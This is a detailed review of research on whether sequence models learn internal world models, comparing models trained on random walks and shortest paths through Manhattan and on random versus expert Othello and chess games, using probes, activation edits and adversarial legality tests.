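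Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model satisfies both the usual objective and the new one perfectly, h(t) is a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this, because the model can always attend to earlier tokens. A belief state need not be a compact map, though, since a vector that recorded every past move would also be one. Any compression has to come from the limited size of the vector, the simplicity of f or the way training works.

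With the original 200,000 training samples, the new objective greatly improved accuracy, to almost 100%, on star graphs with two long arms, with five short arms, and with seven arms of intermediate length. Multi-token prediction and two related methods each failed on at least one of these three types. This is strong evidence that the training paths weren't the obstacle.

Next-latent prediction had a smaller advantage over other objectives that also involve predicting far ahead. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, models with ordinary training solved 33.1% of problems. With an extra objective of predicting one step ahead, they solved 54.8% using next-latent prediction and 39.2% using multi-token prediction. With eight steps, the scores were nearly equal, at 58.7% and 57.3%.

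For ordinary text, the change hardly mattered. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The best next-latent model averaged 59.2% on a set of multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% for a model trained the ordinary way, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Larger models might benefit more, but the researchers didn't test this.

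They also trained models on the Manhattan random walks, where next-latent prediction produced a more consistent internal map than ordinary training. Exploratory data alone therefore don't determine how good the map will be.

### Why data and target are hard to separate

In next-token training, each move is both the label for one prediction and part of the input for the next. Replacing shortest paths with random walks therefore changes the prediction targets as well as the inputs. Someone who thinks exploration helps a model learn a map can accept that the targets matter and reply that random walks work because their next moves are hard to predict without knowing the position.

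Frydenlund makes a related point about the star graphs, calling the choice of input "just as much a form of supervision as the targets themselves". His experiments support this, because the models learned a different method when he hid parts of the correct path, even though the labels stayed the same. The method a model learns depends on the combination of input and label, and in ordinary training the data determine both.

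Researchers can separate them by using labels that aren't the next move. SP-Random Walk in the grid experiment was a partial test of this kind, but its earlier training on Hamiltonian walks makes the result hard to interpret.

A cleaner experiment would train two identical networks from scratch on the same random walks across a complete grid, with a goal named at the start of each walk. One network would predict the next move of the walk, and the other would predict the first move of a shortest path from each node to the goal, using a fixed tie-breaking rule. If the prediction target determines what a network learns, the first should represent which moves are legal, while the second could succeed by tracking only the direction of the goal. If training on random walks is enough to produce a map, both should represent the grid's edges.

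The opposite experiment would give a transformer shortest paths as input and train it to predict all the legal moves at each node. If the third view is right, the network would learn the edges even though every input route was optimal, provided that the routes and labels covered enough of the grid.

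## Do models trained on shortest paths lack a map?

The studies of Manhattan's streets compare training routes more directly than the grid and maze experiments do, because every model learns to predict the next move on routes through the same city. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of their three models had recovered the street map. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the internals of the same models and found a nearly complete map in the one trained on random walks. The two models trained on shortest paths did much worse on the same tests.

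### Three sets of routes through one city

Vafa and colleagues' map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each move goes in one of eight compass directions, and a typical intersection allows only two. The shortest paths connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014, and the noisy shortest paths are alternative routes for such rides. The random walks start at uniformly random intersections, so they cover the city more evenly than the taxi trips.

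| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Current position (linear probe) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The models planned routes well. Nearly all their top-ranked moves were legal, and 96% to 99% of their routes were valid for start-goal pairs outside the training data. The shortest-path model found the shortest path 97% of the time.

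The models did much worse on the compression and distinction tests, which compare the continuations a model allows after two histories. Both shortest-path models usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike, and they often failed to distinguish different places. The random-walk model distinguished places almost perfectly but treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time. Its inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations, since it scored 100% when the compression test was limited to single moves.

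Detours separated the models even more clearly. This table gives the share of routes that were still valid when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's moves with random legal ones:

| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
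| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

An average shortest-path route has about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 68% of routes contain no detour. The shortest-path model's success rate was 69%, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. This may be because its training routes were all optimal, so none included a wrong turn followed by a correction.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They asked each model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm then reconstructed the map using real streets wherever possible, adding a false street only when a route could not be explained without one. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets.

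The model might have had the right map but occasionally produced a wrong direction. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the model's was. They concluded that all three models had incoherent maps, although the random-walk model came closest to a coherent one. They found a similar gap in Othello between models trained on random games and those trained on tournament games.

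### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues began with the large random-walk model, which has 48 layers. They represented each intersection by its difference-of-means vector, the average activations there minus the overall average. To locate the taxi, they looked for the intersection whose vector best matched the current activations. At layer 18, this method located the taxi correctly 99.7% of the time on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, it was correct on at least 90% of visits.

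The teleportation test described earlier checked whether the model uses these vectors. It shifts the taxi's apparent position to another intersection next to the goal and succeeds if the model then makes the correct move for that intersection. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections the researchers could test, it succeeded in more than half of the scenes they tried. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10% to 57%.

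A map has to show how places are connected as well as list them. Beckmann and colleagues tested for these connections in two ways. The first was the street test mentioned earlier, in which they inserted an intersection's vector and fed the model a move. For 76.6% of the streets tested, the vector for the correct next intersection grew the most out of 4,516 candidates.

The other test used eight linear probes, one for each direction. Each probe was fitted to predict, from the model's activations during an ordinary ride, the vector of the intersection that a move in its direction would reach. At intersections not used for fitting, the probes identified the right destination for 89.2% of legal moves, including moves the taxi didn't make. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers before fitting, the score was 0.03%.

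The model also keeps a running record of its position. On rides of about 30 moves, deleting the position information stored at earlier tokens reduced the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six positions restored it to 91.7%. Deleting information about the earlier moves left it at 99.0%. So the model uses its earlier positions, rather than its earlier moves, to track where it is. This differs from the path-dependent algorithm that Baumgartner and colleagues attributed to their shortest-path models on the grid.

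### A compass and a tendency to wander

Each training sequence names the place where the walk will end, even though the walk is random. As with the fixed-endpoint walks on a grid, some moves are slightly more likely than others given that endpoint, so representing the direction to it helps the model predict the next move.

Beckmann and colleagues found such a representation and called it the goal compass. They subtracted each intersection's average activations, so that the result wouldn't depend on where the taxi was, and sorted the remaining activations into 16 groups by the bearing of the goal. If μ(b) is the average for group b and θ(b) its bearing, the compass consists of two directions:

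v(cos) = Σ cos θ(b) · μ(b)

v(sin) = Σ sin θ(b) · μ(b).

For a new activation vector h, with the average activation subtracted, the estimated bearing is the angle whose cosine and sine are proportional to h · v(cos) and h · v(sin). The median error on new rides was 18°.

The model relies on this compass to choose between legal moves. When the researchers set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled in roughly that direction, again with a median error of 18°. When they deleted it, the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but over 99% of moves were still legal. When they deleted two random directions instead, the share stayed at 94%. The intersection vectors raise the scores of legal moves and lower those of illegal ones. The model therefore combines a map with something like the compass rule from the 4×4 grid.

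Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. To find it, Beckmann and colleagues compared moments when a training ride ended at its goal with moments when a ride passed through its goal and carried on. They then changed the activations along this direction at every move. Without this change, the routes that ended at the goal were 3.7 times as long as the shortest path. Pushing the model towards stopping reduced this to 1.26 times, and the share of rides that ended at the goal fell from 95% to 89%. Pushing it the other way increased the length to 4.6 times, and only 42% of rides ended at the goal.

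A model trained on random walks can therefore produce fairly direct routes without any further training. It usually wanders because it imitates its training data, so its wandering is weak evidence of how well it could navigate.

### How a good map can produce illegal moves

The model still makes mistakes even though its map is so accurate. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to errors in locating the taxi on the map.

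The model has a vector for each of 4,516 intersections, but 90% of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. They can't all be perpendicular, so activating one also partly activates others, an arrangement known as superposition. The score of a wrong intersection n is roughly

score(n) = w × cos(angle between n and the true intersection) + noise,

where w is the strength of the true intersection's vector in the activations. The true intersection's own score is w.

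In a typical mild error, w is 360, the cosine is 0.65 and the noise is about 56. The overlap alone gives the wrong intersection a score of 0.65 × 360 = 234. To beat the true intersection, it needs another 126 from noise, a little over twice the usual amount. With thousands of intersections competing, this will sometimes happen. If w were 509, the level the researchers restored weakened vectors to in one experiment, the wrong intersection would need another 178.

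Mild errors usually do no harm, because the model gives similar vectors to intersections that allow the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. When they grouped intersections by their legal moves, 91% of the vectors were closer to the average of their own group than to the average of any other. So if the model places the taxi at the wrong intersection, it will often still pick a legal turn, and the record of recent positions can correct the error. But when w falls further, the model can mistake the taxi's intersection for one with quite different exits, and it then picks a turn that doesn't exist where the taxi really is.

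This happens mostly on rides unlike those in training. The researchers repeated the test used to reconstruct the maps, where the start and goal were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training walks. The taxi left the street network on 8.5% of rides. It made 57% of its illegal moves when it had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such moments made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of the training data.

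To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues weakened the true intersection's vector and added noise in cases where the model was working correctly, and the model began to make illegal moves. When they instead added the true intersection's vector after every move, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in the hardest detour test from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak position signal may not be the whole explanation.

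These results also suggest why Vafa and colleagues' test with random errors produced a better map than the model did. The test changed single directions independently. But when the model confuses two intersections, its errors depend on which intersections have similar vectors, and one error can affect the moves that follow. The model's mistakes could therefore distort a reconstructed map much more than the same number of random ones.

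The two groups also use different standards. Vafa and colleagues require a model's outputs to be consistent with the true map after every possible history. The random-walk model doesn't meet that standard, which matters to someone using it for directions. But whether the model's parameters contain an accurate street map is a separate question, and Beckmann and colleagues' evidence on it is much stronger than a map reconstructed from the model's mistakes.

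### The three training sets compared

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on all three original models. They also measured two smaller random-walk models from Teoh and colleagues, one trained in the ordinary way and one with next-latent prediction.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks, large | Random walks, small | Random walks, small, next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
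| Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Streets found by the probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Intersections with all legal moves identified | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° | 17.3° | 17.6° |
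| Test rides that stay on real streets | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Success with frequent worst-case detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |

All five models have a compass that steers the taxi, so having one doesn't depend on the kind of route they were trained on. But in the rows about intersections and streets, every random-walk model scores above 80%, while neither shortest-path model reaches 25%.

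Some of these tests may be harder for the shortest-path models for reasons unrelated to their maps. In the teleportation scenes, the goal is only two moves from the start. Random walks often end near where they began, but shortest-path routes average 38 moves, so the scenes may be less like the shortest-path models' training data. The edit still raised the success rate over all scenes from 4% to 27% in the shortest-path model and from 6% to 32% in the noisy one. In the random-walk models, the rate rose from almost zero to between 82% and 87%. The shortest-path models therefore use some information about position, but much less consistently than the random-walk models do.

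The test of legal moves favours random-walk models for the same reason the distinction test does. It counts a move as legal only if the intersection's vector gives it a probability above 3%, and a shortest-path model may represent a street without giving it that much probability.

The street probes can fail because they can't locate the taxi. When the researchers used the same method to find the current intersection instead of the next one, it succeeded over 99% of the time in the random-walk models, 50% in the shortest-path model and 33% in the noisy one. If the probes can find a street only after locating the taxi, they found the right street in about 47% of the located cases for the shortest-path model and 37% for the noisy one, compared with about 90% for the large random-walk model. Difficulty locating the taxi therefore explains only part of the gap in street scores.

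### Why the scores were 91% and 12.7%

Vafa and colleagues used a linear probe to identify the current intersection from the shortest-path model with 91% accuracy. Beckmann and colleagues report 12.7% for the same model, which is compatible with the first figure because the two measure different things.

The 91% is the share of moments at which the probe was right. The 12.7% is the share of intersections that the other method identified on at least 90% of visits. A method that identified every intersection on 85% of visits would score 85% on the first measure and zero on the second. The first measure also gives busy intersections more weight, which matters here because some parts of the city have far more taxi trips than others.

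The methods also differ. A fitted probe can combine any directions in the activations that help it answer correctly, while the difference-of-means method uses a single average vector for each intersection. This is consistent with the gap mentioned earlier, where a fitted probe scored 92% and the average vectors scored 54% on the same model. Requiring 90% accuracy at each intersection lowers the score further.

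So the shortest-path model almost always has information about its position, but it seems to lack a representation of each intersection that stays much the same whatever the route and goal. Its results at intersections left out of the fitting also suggest this. A probe can learn a separate rule for each intersection it is fitted on, but it will work at others only if the model represents position in a regular way.

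The model must also have learned a good deal about the streets, because it found the exact shortest path for 97% of new pairs. A sense of direction alone couldn't do that in a city with one-way streets and an irregular layout. The model may mostly know which way to turn at a given place for a given goal. That would be enough on the optimal routes it trained on, and would explain why it fails after a detour. On this evidence, the model has a partial map that works well only along familiar kinds of route.

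### Size, training time and the amount of data

The shortest-path model has only 12 layers and is much smaller than the large random-walk model, but size can't explain the whole difference. Teoh and colleagues' random-walk models are about as small as the shortest-path model, and their maps are about as good as the large model's. They also navigate better than the large model, perhaps because they trained for longer. In the test with random start-goal pairs, the large model put the taxi at the wrong intersection on 1.5% of moves, compared with 0.6% for the small random-walk model without next-latent prediction and 0.2% for the one with it.

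Depth might matter more than size. The small models have 48 narrow layers, and Teoh and colleagues found that adding layers helped substantially while widening them hardly helped. But the noisy-shortest-path model also has 48 layers, and the same architecture as the large random-walk model, yet it identified only 17.1% of intersections.

The most informative comparison is therefore between noisy shortest paths and random walks, which differ mainly in their routes and the amount of data. The random-walk data set is almost three times as large, but the noisy-path model processed more tokens counting repeated passes (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion).

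The order in which abilities appear helps to separate the effect of the kind of route from the effect of the number of tokens. Beckmann and colleagues trained another small model on random walks and measured its abilities during training. The second column gives the approximate total number of tokens, based on about 65,500 per update.

| Updates | Tokens | Legal moves identified | Compass error | Intersections identified | Streets found |
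|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 46 million | 39% | 33° | 4% | 12% |
| 1,500 | 98 million | 87% | 25° | 9% | 21% |
| 3,000 | 197 million | 98% | 21° | 22% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 0.66 billion | 99% | 19° | 71% | 59% |
| 30,000 | 2 billion | 99% | 19° | 95% | 72% |
| 300,000 | 20 billion | 99% | 18° | 99.6% | 83% |

The model learns legal moves and the compass first, then reliable positions and streets. Beckmann and colleagues infer that it first groups intersections by their legal moves and later learns to tell the members of each group apart. It becomes able to handle detours only as it tracks its position more reliably. It succeeded on the hardest detour test 4% of the time after 1,500 updates, 29% after 10,000 and 77% at the end of training. They studied only one training run in this way, so the exact timing may vary.

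After 2 billion tokens, this model identified 95% of intersections and 72% of streets. The noisy-path model reached only 17% and 12%, even though it had far more parameters and had processed four times as many tokens. The two models saw similar numbers of distinct tokens, 2 billion and 1.7 billion. This is strong evidence that the kind of route matters as well as the amount of data.

The case is weaker for the ordinary shortest-path model, which had only 120 million distinct tokens to learn from. After 98 million tokens, the random-walk model identified 9% of intersections and 21% of streets, slightly less than the shortest-path model's 13% and 24%. The comparison is rough, because the shortest-path model could go through its data repeatedly and the random-walk model was still improving quickly. The random-walk model was already far ahead on legal moves, with 87% against 18%, although that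 test favours it.

More training on the same shortest paths doesn't seem to help. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a new 12-layer model on them for 30 passes, or about 3.6 billion tokens counting repeats. Its probe score (0.93), compression (0.11) and distinction recall (0.21) were almost the same as in the original study. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, 69% of its routes were valid, the same as in the original. The original results therefore weren't due to chance in one training run or to stopping too early.

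### Random moves or better coverage?

Besides their randomness, random walks differ from noisy shortest paths in where they start. They start all over the city, while both kinds of shortest path start where taxis picked up passengers. Random walks also use streets that lead away from the goal, which a shortest path rarely does. Either difference could give the model more information about parts of the map that the other data sets cover poorly.

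Some evidence suggests that this matters. When Vafa and colleagues chose starts and goals at random instead of from taxi trips, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to about 75% for the shortest-path model and 65% for the noisy one. The new pairs were about as far apart as typical taxi trips, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The random-walk model's share also fell, to about 80%, but these trips were much longer than its usual ones.

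The noisy paths show that more routes aren't enough if they serve the same trips. The noisy data contained ten times as many routes as the ordinary shortest-path data, but the model trained on it still found fewer streets. This resembles Tong and colleagues' result on grid maps, where new start-goal pairs helped more than extra solutions for the same pairs. Manhattan has about 21 million ordered pairs of different intersections, fewer than the 31 million noisy paths. Training on one shortest path for nearly every pair would therefore be feasible, and would test whether broad coverage can produce a good map without random moves.

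Another explanation is the prediction task. An error about any street raises the loss on random walks, while on shortest paths the model only has to predict one good move towards the goal, and on noisy paths usually one of a few. The compass appears in every model because the goal helps predict all three kinds of route. But since the routes determine what the model has to predict, these experiments can't distinguish this explanation from coverage.

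Training models to predict further ahead changed the results less than changing the routes did. Zhong and colleagues trained shortest-path models to predict up to eight tokens ahead, with and without a penalty that pulls the predicted activation vectors towards those the model later computes. In the best of these models, compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14 and success with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%. On random walks, Teoh and colleagues' next-latent objective raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and success with frequent random detours from 85% to 95%, in tests with shorter trips than the original ones. It also improved the street probes' results in Beckmann and colleagues' comparison from 82% to 95%. No one has yet reported the effect of next-latent prediction on a model trained only on Manhattan's shortest paths.

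## Random play against expert play in Othello and chess

Board games allow the same comparison as Manhattan's streets, with random legal moves in place of random walks and strong play in place of shortest paths. In Othello, a model trained on random games seemed to learn the rules far better than one trained on championship games, but it also had about 180 times as many games to learn from. In later chess experiments, which used data sets of equal size and harder tests, the advantage of random play is much less evident.

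### Two Othello models

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which may have changed several times. Unlike in Connect-4 with very tall columns, a model can't ignore the board when predicting legal moves.

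Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and another on championship games. The input was only the list of squares played. On new games, the top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game model and 5.17% of the time for the championship model. The random-game model hadn't just memorised games, since its error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

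The championship model did learn a lot about the board. A small neural network trained to read the squares from its activations misclassified 9.4% of them at the best layer, compared with 1.7% for the random-game model and about 25% for an untrained one. The championship and random-game models also used the board differently. Li and colleagues altered the representation of one square at a time and measured the effect on the model's top move. The squares that mattered in the random-game model were almost always the ones that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the championship model, as one would expect if it was predicting good moves.

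Vafa and colleagues ran their compression, distinction and detour tests on the same two models. The championship model did much worse on all three, and the gap in compression was even wider than in Manhattan:

| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games without detours | 100% | 100% |
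| Legal games, 1% chance of a random detour per move | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% chance | 5% | 97% |
| Legal games, 50% chance | 1% | 99% |

A game of Othello lasts about 60 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 55% of games have none. The championship model made no illegal moves without detours, so its 66% means that it completed only about a quarter of the games that had at least one. Its error rate of about 5% per move on human games would leave few 60-move games free of errors, but when it chooses its own moves, it can stay in familiar positions.

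Part of the gap between the two models comes from how they were tested. Vafa and colleagues took the boards for the compression and distinction tests from simulated random games, which resemble only the training data of the random-play model. The distinction test can also favour models trained on random moves, as in the Manhattan experiments.

### How much the number of games explains

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, count 23.8 million games in the random data set and 132,588 in the championship one. They trained seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to networks with seven billion parameters, on subsets of both. This table gives the range of illegal top moves across the seven when they started without any language training:

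| Games available | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21–50% | 36–74% |
| 20,000 | 5–18% | 24–38% |
| 200,000 | – | 14–21% |
| 2 million | – | 8–16% |
| Full data set | 4–6% | under 0.1% |

All seven models did better when trained on 20,000 championship games than on 20,000 random games. Each model still made more illegal moves after two million random games than after the full championship set, so the models trained on random games needed many more games to become nearly perfect.

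Yuan and Søgaard's figures show that the kind of play alone can't explain the original gap between 0.01% and 5.17%. They don't establish that championship games teach the rules better, because each model was tested on the kind of game it was trained on, and championship games are probably easier to predict, since strong players repeat openings and patterns. A fairer comparison would test both models on both kinds of game.

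Yuan and Søgaard also mapped the activations of different models onto one another, found similarities of 69% to 97%, and took this as stronger evidence that the models represent the board. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still made many illegal moves, so the features they shared may be far from an accurate representation of the board.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship Othello model had seen too few games. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times the number in the larger source of human Othello games. The larger of his models chose legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes read 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for an untrained network. Training on human games can therefore produce a model whose board state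 linear probes can read, but this tests his explanation only indirectly because he changed the game as well as the amount of data.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) compared random and expert data within chess. They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six data sets and four training objectives. Three data sets contain random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three are 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which the chess program Stockfish plays other programs of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

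They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal history. One counterexample is enough to disprove this, so they built an opponent to find one. The opponent plays white and always moves legally, but it picks its moves to provoke an illegal reply. For each legal move *a* after the history *s*, it computes

f(a) = the highest probability the model gives to any illegal reply after *s* followed by *a*,

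and it plays the move with the highest *f*. Suppose the model's likeliest illegal reply has a probability of 2% after one white move and 30% after another. The opponent plays the second move, and it wins if the illegal reply is also the model's top choice. If it isn't, the game continues and the opponent tries again. The opponent also wins if the model declares the game over too early. A variant adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies instead of taking the highest.

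An error-seeking opponent is a much harder test than detours. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 97% of games. An opponent playing at random succeeded in 67%, and one that always played the move the model ranked lowest, as in Vafa and colleagues' worst-case detours, succeeded in 52%. The Othello model's near-perfect detour scores may therefore be weak evidence of how it would do against an error-seeking opponent.

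### Half a million games of each kind

The two data sets of 500,000 games allow the most direct comparison. These results are for ordinary next-token training. The last four rows give the share of games in which the model broke the rules. Balogh and Jelasity began each game with ten moves from the model's own training data.

| | Random games | Millionbase games |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves on new games of the same kind | 96.3% | 96.4% |
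| Error-seeking opponent (variant with summed probabilities) | 100% | 100% |
| Random opponent | 95% | 82% |
| Model plays both sides, with white's illegal moves corrected | 42% | 51% |
| Model plays both sides without correction | 62% | 76% |

Neither kind of data has a consistent advantage. Both models fail completely against the strongest opponent. The random-game model does worse than the Millionbase model against a random opponent, but better when each model plays itself.

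Even the result against the random opponent depends on what counts as a mistake, because the random-game model often signalled the end of a game that wasn't over. Counting only illegal moves, the random opponent succeeded about 61% of the time against the random-game model and 72% against the Millionbase model. These figures are approximate because the two kinds of error that Balogh and Jelasity list don't add up to their totals. The random-game model isn't clearly better, even though its training games are longer and contain 48 million moves, compared with 37 million in the Millionbase data set.

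### Large data sets and unfamiliar openings

With more data, the models trained on expert and human games look the most reliable:

| | 10 million random | 8 million Stockfish | 16 million Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in the training data | 0.97 billion | 0.64 billion | 1.14 billion |
| Legal moves on new games of the same kind | 99.86% | 99.77% | 99.85% |
| Broken by the error-seeking opponent (summed probabilities) | 99% | 64% | 48% |
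| Broken by a random opponent | 67% | 15% | 11% |
| Average length of games against a random opponent | 107 moves | 52 moves | 50 moves |

The Lichess model concentrates its probability on a few good moves, so Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its moves brought games back towards positions like those in its training data, even when the opponent played strangely. To test this, they began games with random legal moves instead of human openings. The original error-seeking opponent had broken the model in just under 39% of games from human openings. It succeeded in 67% of games after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The random opponent's success rate rose from 11% with human openings to 50% after 60 random moves.

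The Lichess model probably also looked more reliable because its games were shorter. A model that has learned from good games can checkmate a random opponent quickly, whereas a model that plays at random has longer games, which give its opponent many more chances to cause an error. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many of the models became extremely unreliable beyond that point. Fewer of the Lichess model's games would have lasted that long.

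Poor play after a strange opening isn't enough to prove that a model has stopped tracking the board. In Karvonen's experiments, his larger model's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish fell from 70% to 17% after 20 random moves, but rose to 43% when he added a vector representing high player skill to its activations. The random moves had apparently led the model to imitate weak players. Illegal moves are better evidence of a gap in what a model has learned, because weak players have to follow the rules too.

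None of the 24 models was sound, and a further 24 with the LLaMA architecture failed in the same way. But the test with unfamiliar openings doesn't show that random games would have been better training data. The same opponent made the model trained on 10 million random games fail 97% of the time after only ten random moves of the kind it had trained on. The Lichess model failed 86% of the time after 60 random moves. About half of the random-game model's failures were false endings, so the two figures are hard to compare, but they aren't evidence that random data is better. The random-game model was clearly better at marking the end of a game. It correctly marked the end of 68% of games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, without marking an end earlier, compared with 31% for the Lichess model.

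Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a 270-million-parameter model, which consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data. The two results are compatible because a model can handle most unusual positions and still fail in the ones an opponent finds by searching for its weaknesses.

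### Illegal moves and bad moves

A model can predict expert games well without distinguishing illegal moves from bad ones. For example, strong players almost never make a legal move that gives away the queen for nothing, and they never move a rook diagonally, which is illegal. A model can give both moves a probability near zero and have an almost perfect loss. In random games, the queen move is as likely as any other legal move, so a model that gives it a probability near zero incurs a large loss.

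One of Balogh and Jelasity's other objectives removes this difference by training the model on all the legal moves in each position instead of only the move the player chose. The model writes a move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, such as e2 and e4. At the start of a game, white can move any of eight pawns or two knights, so the target gives each of their ten starting squares a probability of 1/10. Each of these pieces has two possible destinations, which each get a probability of 1/2 given the starting square.

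This helped the models trained on expert games more than those trained on random ones. On new games of the same kind, the Lichess model's share of illegal moves fell from 0.15% to 0.02%, and the Stockfish model's from 0.23% to 0.09%. For the model trained on 10 million random games, it stayed at about 0.15%. Random games may already teach a model which moves are legal, because any legal move can come next. It didn't work with little data, though. With 500,000 games, the Millionbase model's error rate fell only from 3.6% to 3.3%, and the random-game model's rose from 3.7% to 4.6%.

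With the new objective, a random opponent broke the Lichess model in 91% of games instead of 11%, close to the 87% for the model trained on 10 million random games. But the games also lasted 132 moves on average instead of 50, so many came close to the 150-move limit or passed it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude from the longer games that this objective teaches the rules better, although some of the extra length must come from aimless play, since a model trained to treat all legal moves alike no longer favors winning ones. The opponent's success rates alone therefore don't show which objective is better.

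This is close to the experiment proposed earlier for the grid, with expert routes as input and all legal moves as labels. The drop in illegal moves supports the view that the prediction task matters, since the games were the same. However, Balogh and Jelasity ran their random-opening test only on models trained to predict the next move, so it doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar positions.

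Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, went further and trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on 10 million human games to output the contents of all 64 squares after every move, along with details such as castling rights. The largest versions got at least 99.9% of positions in new human games exactly right. On random games cut to the same lengths as human games, they got 96.6% to 99.0% right. A model trained on human games can therefore learn how moves change the board, even in positions that humans would hardly ever reach, if the training target requires it. Accuracy again fell on longer games. On random games at full length, the best model got about 80% of positions right, and one of the other large models got only 61%.

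### Do the models use the board that probes find?

Balogh and Jelasity also question whether the boards that researchers read from a model's activations affect its moves. They trained linear probes on the last layer of each of their models and found three signs that these boards don't affect the moves.

They first compared two gradients at the last layer. One gives the direction in which the activations would have to change to reduce the probe's error, and the other the direction that would reduce the error in the predicted move:

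distance = 1 − cos(gradient of the probe's loss, gradient of the move loss).

The average distance was between 0.966 and 1.000 in all 24 models, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probe and the move prediction use separate parts of the activations.

They also built an opponent that picks legal moves to maximize the probe's error. This raised the error, but caused the model trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move only 54% of the time, less often than random moves did. Only 14% of the model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe reported (19% for the Lichess model), so errors in the probe's board don't explain most of them.

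Finally, they trained some models to predict both the next move and the board. This raised the Lichess probe's accuracy from 97% to almost 100%, but the error-seeking opponent's success (with summed probabilities) fell only from 48% to 42%. When the training data was 10 million random games, the opponent's success didn't fall at all.

The gradients are the weakest of the three. They were almost perpendicular, but so are two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions. A gradient also shows how to correct the remaining errors, not which information the model used. If a model can already identify the legal moves, most of its remaining loss comes from failing to predict which one the player will choose, and a better representation of the board wouldn't reduce that loss. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the gradients were just as close to perpendicular in models trained on all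 legal moves, where the player's choice doesn't affect the loss.

Experiments that edit a model's internal representation of the board suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the activations of an Othello model trained on random games, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missing and wrongly included moves, from 2.68 to 0.12.

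Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They had found that the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for probes for black and white.

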